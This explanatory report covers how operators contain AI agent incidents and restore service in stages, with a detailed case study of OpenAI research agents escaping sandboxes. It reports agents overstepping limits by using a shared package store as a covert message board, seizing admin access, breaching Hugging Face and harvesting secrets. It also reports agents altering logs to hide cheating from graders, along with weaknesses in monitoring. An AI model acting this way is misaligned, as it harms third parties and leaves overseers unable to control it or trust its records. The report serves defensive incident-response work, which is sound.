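# Containing AI deployments after safety incidents and returning them to service in stages

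## What containment and staged restoration involve

When an AI system has done harm or come close to it, the operator's response begins with containment and ends with staged restoration. Containment stops the harmful activity, usually before anyone knows what caused it. Staged restoration returns the system to use one part at a time, and each expansion depends on evidence from the parts already running. Computer network defenders have worked in roughly this way for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

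Suppose a company runs an agent service that orders supplies for several hundred client firms, including a few hospitals. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as reading a stock list or placing an order on a supplier's website. To do this it holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify it to other computers. Then the monitoring team notices that some agents have logged in to a supplier's internal systems with credentials that nobody gave them. The operator can shut down the whole service, which would leave every client unable to order anything, or it can withdraw the login tool only for the clients where the team saw the behaviour. The second option is much less disruptive, provided the team has seen every case. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns in its incident-response framework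 that operators who fail to grasp the scope of an AI incident may end up suspending far more than they need to.

A *safety incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside what its operator authorised. The strange logins count as an incident even if the agents touched nothing after logging in. *Containment* is the set of steps that stop an incident from continuing or spreading, before its cause is fully known. A *unit* is any part of the system that the operator can stop, restrict or restart separately, such as a model version, a tool, a cluster of computers or a group of customers. The supply company can stop the login tool alone only if somebody built it to be switched off separately. A *scope audit* is an investigation of which systems, credentials, data, models and outside parties the incident touched. A *resumption condition* is a requirement,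 fixed in advance, that a unit must meet before it runs again or reaches more people. A *stage* is a period in which a unit runs with a fixed limit on users, tools, permissions or traffic.

The usual starting point for general incident response is SP 800-61, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of an incident from federal law. The definition covers events that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, and violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. It clearly covers the borrowed credentials, but probably not a model that gives a patient the wrong dose during normal, permitted use, which is one reason AI operators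 need the wider term.

### The order of the work

The work starts with detection, followed by containment, a scope audit, removal of the cause, a conditional restart and then wider use. At the supply company, the monitoring team sees the logins. The operator withdraws the tool from the clients concerned, cancels the credentials and restricts network egress, the traffic allowed to leave its own computers. Investigators search the records to find every supplier and client involved. They need records that an ordinary security team may not keep: CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, a framework from an industry coalition, lists prompts, the model's activity, tool executions and changes to an agent's memory. Engineers then remove the cause and restart the repaired agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a program cannot reach anything important. If the agents meet the resumption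 conditions there, a few clients get the tool back with a daily cap on orders, and the rest get it later.

NIST calls the later phases eradication and recovery. Nelson and colleagues write that eradication includes deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and closing the vulnerabilities an attacker exploited. Recovery means restoring systems and confirming that they work normally.

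The phases overlap because operators have to contain an incident before they understand it. On the second day, investigators may find the same logins at a client whom nobody had restricted, and the operator must return to containment. Nelson and colleagues warn more generally that a superficial search leads an organisation to underestimate an incident, which can then continue indefinitely on other targets unnoticed. According to the *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, finding the cause can take weeks. To cover that period, the guidebook calls for a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment. Containment measures therefore need expiry dates. NIST distinguishes between an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that they must remove within two weeks, and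 a permanent solution.

Nelson and colleagues allow recovery to begin during the response, but they want root causes fixed before a restored system goes back into production. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted training of its most capable models on 1 October 2026, while a broad review of its models' activity was still going on. The review followed the July incident at the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

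Steps in the sequence can also conflict. Leaving misbehaving agents running for another hour lets an operator learn more about what they are doing, but it also gives them more time to cause harm. NIST's guidance permits this kind of observation in some cases, after the operator consults its legal department, but warns that the delay can be dangerous because an intruder may gain further access.

NIST's previous edition, from 2012, presented this process as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this model suited a time when most incidents were narrow and ended within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them.

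### Three schemes for AI systems

The 2025 revision is deliberately general. It leaves out detailed instructions because these change too quickly for a fixed document, and it is meant for organisations of every kind. NIST, which published the revision, has yet to publish its guidance on AI incidents, but it has proposed one workstream on attacks against AI systems and another on AI misuse and malfunction. In the meantime, others have adapted the general scheme.

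The earliest of the three considered here is now mostly of historical interest, but its list of measures has held up. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, took NIST's 2012 phases and asked what a developer could actually do to a model already in customers' hands. They arrived at five kinds of measure:

- restrictions on users, by blocking some or by admitting only those on an approved list;
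- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities or features, such as filtering outputs or ending customers' ability to retrain the model;
- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on certain tools;
- shutdown, which runs from withdrawal from the market to destroying the model.

The paper adds to NIST's guidance a range of options between on and off. It also calls for customers in safety-critical work to have a fallback agreed in advance, whether an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In one of its hypothetical cases, about 15% of requests to a model begin to produce answers unrelated to the question overnight. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory answers, cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. Those users keep getting the strange answers, so before dawn the team on duty shuts the model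 down without waking the chief executive. The partial cutoff was a reasonable first step, and it also tested whether a full shutdown was needed.

As its authors state, the toolkit works only where the developer controls access, so it is of little use once a model's files are public. It is also dated. Limits on tools and on autonomy, which matter most for an agent service, make up only two of its twenty entries.

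*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the most severe incidents, catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It splits the response into containment, which stops the incident, and threat neutralisation, which ensures that it will not resume. A contained system may only be dormant, so relaxing containment before neutralising the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment. NIST's "eradication" is similar to neutralisation, but Gruetzemacher requires the operator to complete neutralisation before lifting any restriction.

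Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, systems interact too fast or depend on each other too tightly, and the trouble ends when the connection is broken. This calls for circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs designed for a quick reset, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. In an adversarial incident, the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. He prescribes escalating measures for these, each held in place until verification is complete. He grades severity in three classes. Class 0 needs only local measures, up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 extends to whole cloud regions and networks, and Class 2 to power supply and other critical infrastructure. Nearly all incidents an ordinary operator will face are Class 0. His rule of proportion applies to these too, so a measure is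 justified once the damage from the incident is of the same order as the damage the measure would do. The supply company would therefore weigh the harm from further intrusions against the harm from hospitals being unable to order.

Somebody has to decide whether the agents used those credentials because they were the shortest way to finish an order or because the agents were evading a restriction they had registered. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't cover how to recognise the difference during detection, and he calls the line between the two sorts of containment underdeveloped. An operator who cannot tell has some reason to keep the agents restricted, since a quick reset is safe only if the incident was accidental. This means a longer outage for customers whose agents may have done nothing wrong.

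*AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into an agent's own execution loop, so that the response is as fast as the agent. That looks attractive for accidents, but it seems weak as the only safeguard against an adversarial system, because the control sits so close to the agent it has to restrain.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the repair into three timed stages. Within the first hour, staff block known bad inputs, switch on filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they extend these measures to related cases, largely through automated analysis. Over the following days or weeks, they fix the source, for instance by updating the classifiers that screen outputs or by adjusting the model. Each stage has entry and exit criteria, a named owner and a watch period afterward. At least one containment action must be ready to run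 within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whether or not anyone knows the cause, and investigation continues in parallel. This guidance is more specific than NIST's, but it is based on Microsoft's own operating experience and includes no measurements of how well it works.

Microsoft's stages cover repair, and all three schemes give little detail on returning a system to use in stages. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model capable of catastrophic failure, with extensive testing and preferably outside auditors. They mention vaccine trials, where a safety board can recommend a restart, a continued halt or a slow start with more testing. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems return in a diagnostic "safe mode" until verification is complete. None of the three schemes specifies how many users a repaired system should have at first, or for how long.

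### How this differs from an ordinary outage

When a payment server fails, engineers find the defect, move traffic to another machine and check that the service recovers. Much of that routine depends on the fault being local. A language model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Every server running the model has the same weights, so moving traffic between them doesn't avoid a flaw in the weights. Going back to an older version may not help either, because it may have the same flaw. In the overnight case described by O'Brien and colleagues, the developer keeps its earlier models offline until it has tested them for this. NIST's advice to restore from clean backups still applies, but a saved model can be treated as clean only after someone has checked it for the particular fault.

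Some faults lie outside the model, and stopping only the affected part of the deployment is then enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, states that responders must treat prompts, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority as primary objects of an incident, alongside models and data. A permission set too broadly for one client, for example, may affect only that client. However, Microsoft notes that training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and the user's own context can combine to produce bad behaviour, and that an investigation may narrow down the factors without ever isolating one defect.

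Unlike a broken disk, an AI system may also react to a repair, and so may the people misusing it. Microsoft thinks lists of blocked inputs will not work as a permanent fix, because adversaries adapt to them. It is less certain that the model itself would react. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a deceptive model could recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical scenario in which systems avoid attention until containment is relaxed, and cites experiments in which models showed deception and resistance to shutdown. Even without such behaviour, a repair can be less thorough than it looks. Engineers often retrain a faulty model by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rates the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the version based on human ratings steers a model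 away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability to produce them.

A service can be fully available while it is unsafe. The supply company's agents placed orders on time throughout the incident. In Microsoft's example, a gap in a safety classifier yields thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first, without necessarily slowing the service. One successful test doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the same prompt can produce a different answer next time. If a fault appears independently in one run out of a thousand, a test of 100 runs will miss it about nine times in ten, and it takes roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that customer contracts may guarantee a minimum uptime, which puts pressure on a developer to redeploy a dangerous model, and they advise writing in exceptions beforehand.

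## Dividing an AI system into units that can be isolated

An agent at the supply company runs on one version of a model, as part of one job, with certain tools, on one cluster of computers and for one client. The operator can isolate any of these, and each choice stops something different. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, and a workload is one training run, evaluation or service job.

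| Line of division | What a cut stops | What it leaves running | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or checkpoint | Every use of one version, wherever it runs | Services on other models | Routing by version, a record of which version handled each task, and a tested fallback |
| Workload | One job | Other jobs, including those on the same model | An identifier for each job and a control point that can refuse it |
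| Tools and permissions | One kind of action, such as running code | Tasks that don't need the tool | A gateway for all tool calls, with separate permissions for each client |
| Network zone or cluster | Traffic into or out of a group of computers | Computation inside the zone, and all other zones | Network controls for each zone, and local copies of whatever it used to fetch from outside |
| Customer group or region | Service to some customers | Service to everyone else | A reliable way to tell customers apart, and separate data and credentials for each group |

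Withdrawing a model is fairly easy when few people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after building new evaluations and monitoring. Isolating models individually works less well when several misbehave. In its technical report on the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Withdrawing only the research model would have left the second one running. An operator also needs to know the *model lineage*, the record of which models its engineers trained from other models or on their outputs, because a flaw may pass from one model to the next.

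Stopping a single workload takes more preparation. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs. As Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*, each job gets an ID from Control Room and presents it with each request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system terminates the job, the engine refuses its requests within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache the engine uses to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI put the check in the engine because researchers' code is scattered and changes too often to hold a critical safety control. Every research workload that runs agents must also have an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

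Before Control Room existed, OpenAI had to divide its systems more coarsely, starting with the tools a run could use. Immediately after the July incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one. Safety and alignment work moved to more secure environments first, and by mid-August many workloads involving Astra, its upcoming model, were still waiting to move.

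Cutting off a system's network access can leave most of its work running if the operator has prepared substitutes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Agents in training still use browsers and other tools, but on an "offline world" of stored web material that OpenAI had to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the company's barriers as a sandbox that limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine that separates the workload from the physical computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Agents inside the perimeter may still be able to affect one another.

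Dividing a system by customer requires knowing who the customers are. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can identify its paying users fairly easily, but may know little about people who reach the model through another company's application. To separate those people, the intermediary company has to check their identities and share data with the developer. An operator that cannot tell which users to cut off has to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 because it could not separate users by nationality.

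### Cell-based architecture

An operator can prepare the last two kinds of cut in advance by dividing a service into cells. A cell is a complete, independent copy of the service that handles a share of its customers. It has its own servers and database and a fixed maximum size, so the operator adds cells as demand grows. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used cells for more than a decade, and its *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes the design in detail. The idea comes from ships, where watertight walls keep a breach in the hull from flooding the whole vessel.

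Each request carries a partition key, usually an identifier such as a customer number, that determines which cell handles it. A router in front of the cells reads the key and forwards the request. AWS recommends that this router do as little else as possible, since every cell depends on it. A separate control plane, the administrative part of the system, creates cells, moves customers between them and updates the router to match.

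Suppose the supply company now handles 1,000,000 agent tasks a day and divides them evenly among 20 cells. If the operator stops one cell, 50,000 tasks (5%) stop and the other 950,000 continue. AWS asks designers to consider whether a 5% failure rate for all customers is better than a 100% failure rate for 5% of them. Concentrating the failure is usually better for containment because the operator knows whose data to examine, although a hospital in the stopped cell would probably prefer the 5% failure rate.

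Smaller cells reduce the damage further. With 100 cells, stopping one would affect only 1% of tasks, but the company would have five times as many copies to manage, and its largest client might be too big for any single cell. A cell that runs its own copy of a large language model also needs enough specialised chips to hold the model, which limits how small the cell can be. The other disadvantages AWS lists are extra complexity, more infrastructure, specialised operating tools and the router itself. But an operator doesn't always have to buy more machines. In one AWS example, the operator regroups 30 existing servers into cells.

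Two of AWS's recommendations are useful after an incident. The router should have an override table that lets staff send a customer to a specific cell, for instance to quarantine that customer. The operator should also build, from the first day, a way to move customers between cells. AWS's procedure is to copy the customer's data to the new cell, make the new copy the official one, redirect traffic and delete the old data. After a safety incident, staff have to check the data before copying it, or they may carry an agent's corrupted memory into a clean cell, and they should keep the old copy for investigators.

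AWS supports the design with engineering reasoning and its own experience rather than measured outage rates. It developed cells mainly to limit the damage from overload and faulty software updates, and an agent that looks for a way out of its cell is harder to contain.

### One cell or two for each customer

If each customer uses only one cell, a fault in that cell cuts off all of its customers. AWS also uses shuffle-sharding, which gives each customer a random combination of workers, such as servers, that partly overlaps with other customers' combinations. Cortex, an open-source store for monitoring data, adopted shuffle-sharding because one customer could otherwise exhaust the memory and disrupt everyone.

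AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a system with eight workers that assigns two to each customer. Eight workers can form 28 different pairs, so if one customer's requests crash both of its workers, only the customers with the same pair, 1 in 28, lose service completely. A customer who shares just one of the crashed workers can continue if its software retries on the other one. If the workers were divided into four fixed pairs, the same crash would cut off a quarter of customers. (AWS's blog post *Shuffle Sharding* gives 56 pairs because it counts each one twice.)

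The supply company could do the same with its 20 cells. The number of pairs is

C(20,2) = (20 × 19) / 2 = 190.

If customers are of equal size and spread evenly over the pairs, a fault that disables one pair cuts off 1/190 of customers completely, or about 0.5%. With one cell per customer, a fault in a single cell cuts off 5%.

Each of the two disabled cells also belongs to 18 other pairs, so another 36 pairs lose one of their two cells. Customers assigned to those pairs can continue only if the healthy cells have enough spare capacity. The 18 healthy cells would have to take over about 94,700 tasks a day, which would raise the load on each from 50,000 to roughly 55,300. The company therefore needs every cell to be able to handle about 10.5% more than its normal load.

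The arithmetic is much less favourable for contamination, meaning corrupted data, stolen credentials or harmful instructions that pass from one agent to another. If one customer's agents contaminate both of their cells, the contamination can reach every customer who uses either cell. That covers 37 of the 190 pairs (1 + 36), or 19.5%, compared with 5% if each customer used a single cell. Even contamination of one cell would expose 19 of the 190 pairs, or 10%.

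Contamination that travels with a customer's data could also spread further. Together, the customers in those 36 neighbouring pairs use all of the other 18 cells, so the contamination could reach the whole service in one more step. If each customer used only one cell, it could not spread this way unless the cells shared something else.

AWS can limit overlap in its domain-name service, Route 53, because it has far more workers. It assigns each customer domain four of 2,048 virtual name servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and ensures that no two domains share more than two servers. The supply company has only twenty cells. If it forbade any overlap between different pairs, it would have ten fixed pairs, and a fault that disabled one pair would cut off 10% of customers.

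AWS doesn't count shuffle-sharding across cells as cell-based architecture, because a cell should be self-contained, and it says the method is harder to use for components that store data. Agents usually have stored memory, files and credentials, so one cell per customer seems the better default for an agent service, with paired cells for tasks that only read information, such as checking a stock list. A hospital could have a second cell on standby, provided that nothing passes to it until staff have checked the hospital's data.

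### Shared services and how to map them

These percentages hold only if the cells are separate. A *shared service* is a component that several units use and through which a fault can spread from one unit to another. AWS warns that dependencies between cells can quickly eliminate their benefits, and that it never intended cells to protect against the failure of something they all depend on. If all 20 cells at the supply company use one login system, an outage in that system stops 1,000,000 tasks a day instead of 50,000.

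Shared services can undo a division in several ways:

- A package store supplies software to workloads. If cells can write to it as well as read from it, an agent in one cell can leave files there for an agent in another.
- A credential that works in every cell lets an intruder in one of them reach the others' resources, and cancelling it interrupts them all.
- A common logging system holds the evidence for every cell. If an agent can alter it, investigators may be unable to say which cells are clean.
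- A model registry, from which the cells load their weights, can deliver one corrupted file to all of them.

In the July incident, OpenAI's workloads had no direct internet access, but agents got out through a package store that many workloads shared. OpenAI now warns of "transitive paths", which are indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. Hardware can also provide an indirect route. Engadget reports that agents OpenAI had assigned to test its safeguards found a way to communicate through a processor's cache.

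The controls that stop a unit are also shared services, and their designers have to decide what happens when they fail. AWS prefers a router that keeps using its last known table when the control plane is down. This helps availability, but if an operator tries to quarantine a customer during the outage, the router will keep sending that customer's tasks to the old cell. OpenAI made the opposite choice for Control Room. Raj explains that the inference engine rejects every request if Control Room is unavailable, so a fault in that one service could halt model output across OpenAI's research. An agent service could reasonably use both rules, blocking supplier logins when it cannot check permissions but still letting agents read stock lists.

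To find these connections before an incident, an operator can start from the worksheet that AWS recommends for confirming that a failure in one cell would not affect the others. It lists each component of a cell, how the component might fail, how likely the failure is and what would reduce the harm. The worksheet is useful for finding out what stops when a component breaks. It is less suited to finding out what one agent can do to another, because a service can carry harmful data between agents without failing.

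The operator therefore needs a second list that records, for every unit, which services it reads from, which it writes to and where its credentials come from. Staff then trace each of these connections through any further services it leads to. Suppose cell 3 writes its activity to a common log. A weekly job selects successful conversations from the log as training data, engineers use the data to adjust the model, and all 20 cells load the new version from the registry. An agent in cell 3 has now influenced every cell, although a network diagram would show no connection between the cells.

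Staff should compare the finished map with actual traffic and login records, since documentation goes out of date. They can also switch off one service at a time in a drill and see which cells stop. For each connection they find, they can give every cell its own copy of the service, make the service read-only, or accept the connection and treat the cells as one unit during containment. OpenAI reported in August that since July it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the access rights that workloads hold whether or not they need them. Its technical report also describes two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that a failure in one does not open the other.

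### When every cell runs the same model

A cell can have its own servers, data and credentials and still run the same weights as the other 19. If the weights are at fault, stopping one cell seems to achieve very little. Suppose the model misuses a login once in every 100,000 tasks and the full service handles a million tasks a day. It would average ten misuses a day, and stopping one of the 20 cells would reduce this to 9.5. If the operator moved that cell's customers to the remaining cells, the average would return to ten.

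This objection is correct about flaws in a model that already runs everywhere. Cells can still limit the consequences, because corrupted memory or a stolen password can stay in one cell even when every cell has the flaw that led to it. They also help when a new version is released. AWS installs changes in a few cells at a time and reverses them at any sign of failure. With the same approach, staff may catch a flawed model while it handles only 50,000 tasks a day.

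When a model already runs in all 20 cells, the operator can instead restrict its tools, permissions or uses in every cell at once. If three tasks in ten require a supplier login, withdrawing the login tool leaves 700,000 tasks a day running. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose customers discover how to run its model as a persistent agent, after which political operatives use it to destabilise a small country. The developer limits prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit several months later.

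Some experimental evidence supports this reply. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks computers outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its commercial coding product, could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its level under the lighter instructions OpenAI uses for research models. The same model can therefore be much safer in one setting than in another. But these results come from one company and one type of evaluation, and even a low remaining rate may matter across a million tasks a day.

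Restricting a tool does not prevent harm that the model can cause without it. A model can give instructions for making a weapon using only text, and a model that can still run code may find another way to do what the missing tool did. Restricting a tool also has little advantage over a full shutdown when most of the service depends on that tool. If nine tasks in ten at the supply company needed a supplier login, withdrawing the tool would stop most of the service. Restrictions on use, in turn, work only if the operator can tell what a customer is doing.

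Sometimes the operator cannot rely on the separation between customers either. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, outsiders use a leaked model to defeat a developer's filters and obtain dangerous biological information. The developer considers keeping the service open for pre-approved customers and safety testers, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep using the model. It withdraws the model from everyone, and its safety-critical customers switch to their fallbacks.

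## Stopping the activity and cutting off access

When the monitoring team at the supply company notices the strange logins, the agents are still running, and the operator should already have decided who can stop them. If only a senior manager can, the agents carry on while the staff on duty try to reach one. If anybody can, a nervous engineer may cut off a hospital's orders over a harmless log entry. It is reasonable to let the person on duty stop any single job without asking, because a stop often can't wait an hour for someone more senior. Restarts usually can wait that long, so they can be left to the senior person, along with shutdowns of the whole service.

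After the decision, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Halt the job. An agent that loses a password or a connection while it is running can look for another.
2. Close the network paths into and out of the affected units. This also restrains any agents that are doing the same thing unnoticed.
3. Revoke credentials, beginning with those that work in many places, because staff rarely know on the first day which ones an agent has copied.
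4. Remove the accounts and other footholds that the agents created. A foothold is anything that lets an intruder return later, such as an extra administrator account, and it can outlast the job.
5. Copy the evidence, then rebuild the damaged systems from clean software.

Staff may have to copy some evidence much earlier than the list suggests. Ending a program erases whatever it held in memory, and deleting an account may delete the record of what its user did. Copying everything first would preserve the evidence but let the agents keep working in the meantime. Staff can partly avoid this conflict by disconnecting a machine from the network and copying its memory before switching it off, or by disabling an account without deleting it.

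It also helps to store logs where agents cannot change them. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders would not notice their cheating. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. If operators must choose between preserving evidence and quickly stopping agents that are doing serious harm, they should usually stop the agents. Losing evidence makes the scope audit harder, but so does letting an intrusion continue, because investigators then have more activity to audit.

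### The first containment at OpenAI

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident included two attempts at containment, about two weeks apart, and the first failed. The incident began with research models that OpenAI was training in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. On 12 May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet.

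An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response in July still did not know how significant the messages were.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce attacks.

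The agents kept their access for another week, until the volume of their activity knocked the store offline late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the known vulnerable paths blocked. New workloads no longer received the credential that agents had shared. That day, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed.

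OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

The responders took several of the right steps in a sensible order. But they treated the problem as a break-in at one server and blocked only the route they had found. The new store still connected the sandboxes to the outside, so agents that found another weakness in it could get out again. The three failed attempts on 6 July were weak evidence that the repair was sufficient, because many agents would keep trying.

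The rebuild also kept the same evaluation tasks. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents searched elsewhere for answers to tasks they could not solve, and the rebuild did not address this.

Preserving the storage did not prevent the second escape either. OpenAI notes that rebuilding the store cleared the message board as a side effect. Investigators presumably still had the old messages in the preserved storage, but the evaluations restarted before the people in charge understood what those messages implied.

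A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It would have ended one evaluation and might have led someone to inspect the store a week sooner. But the research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased over one of the training runs that contributed to this model, and stopping the evaluation would not have removed that behaviour.

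### The second containment

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, partly with credentials they had found exposed on the public internet. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network led the company to its own agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud service that stores them, took control of an underlying machine, and created a new administrator account. Microsoft's 60-minute limit for a first containment action is much shorter, but it starts when an incident is declared, and an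 operator may need time after an alert to confirm that there is one.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six pods (small groups of running programs) that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories in the store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts, including the one created the previous afternoon, which had existed for about eight hours.

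OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere. At first it blocked all outbound network access from the research sandboxes, and it required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine. It cut the sandboxes off from the package store and later removed the store from that environment. It reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began completely rebuilding the affected cluster, including its database and storage. Withdrawing the models took longer because staff had to find every affected checkpoint.

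The second attempt was broader because OpenAI no longer assumed that it knew every route out. In early July it had blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable and left others open. On 20 July it blocked everything and then decided what to allow again. This disrupted unrelated research but also protected against undiscovered weaknesses. Blocking everything first seems the better default after an initial containment has failed.

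Preserving evidence also helped OpenAI. The agents had stored files in an account on another company's service, and OpenAI arranged to preserve the files before removing them from public view. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and that it had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package store in its investigation. This was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion. The responders had good reason to delete the files at once, because they contained sensitive credentials, but doing so might have delayed this discovery.

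### Pausing unless the alert is false

In August OpenAI made pausing the default when responders are unsure about a serious alert. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

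Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to justify letting the evaluation continue. The activity was real, so they could not have shown that the alert was false, and their judgement that the activity was tolerable would no longer have been enough. The rule would have helped only if the system had classed the activity as a likely violation of a critical boundary. It also depends on people, though OpenAI says it is building a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and that its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

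The two half-hours do not cover the whole delay, because the first begins only when the monitoring system has found something. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewing model checks frontier training runs at the end of each agent's turn, and also when an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A single turn can involve a lot of work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If it succeeds and everyone meets the targets, the longest delay between an act and a pause would be roughly

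30 + 30 + 30 = 90 minutes,

plus the time the reviewing model needs. This is much better than the delay on 19 July, but agents can do considerable harm in 90 minutes. On 11 July, only 26 minutes passed between their first extraction of data from a Hugging Face server and the appearance of Hugging Face credentials on the message board.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extends the requirement to every use with tools. In August, it estimated that monitoring needs extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, so a workload that needs 1,000 chips to run its model would need about 200 more for monitoring. The figure varies substantially between workloads.

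To limit the cost, the system uses cheap checks to decide where to use expensive ones. NDTV Profit describes a first layer of activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Whatever they flag goes to the reviewing model, and an investigative agent examines the cases that still look suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of unflagged activity. If the probes always missed a certain behaviour, it would have to occur about 14 times before there was an even chance that at least one instance reached the reviewing model, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51. This sampling is reasonable for catching repeated misbehaviour, but it would probably miss a single escape. Frontier training runs and the internal use of Codex go straight to the reviewing model.

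### Replaying the July activity

To test the new monitors, OpenAI ran them on the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that in this test, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert at that point would have given responders following the new rule ample time to prevent the breach.

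A replay is still weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the monitors. For its investigation, it had also improved the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. If the replay used the improved versions, they had an advantage that no monitor will have in a new incident. A replay of one known attack also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every agent would have raised the alarm just as early.

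The recording is also fixed, and the July agents ran without these monitors, so the replay cannot show whether agents would behave differently, or hide more, when monitored. It also does not test the responders, who had an accurate alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

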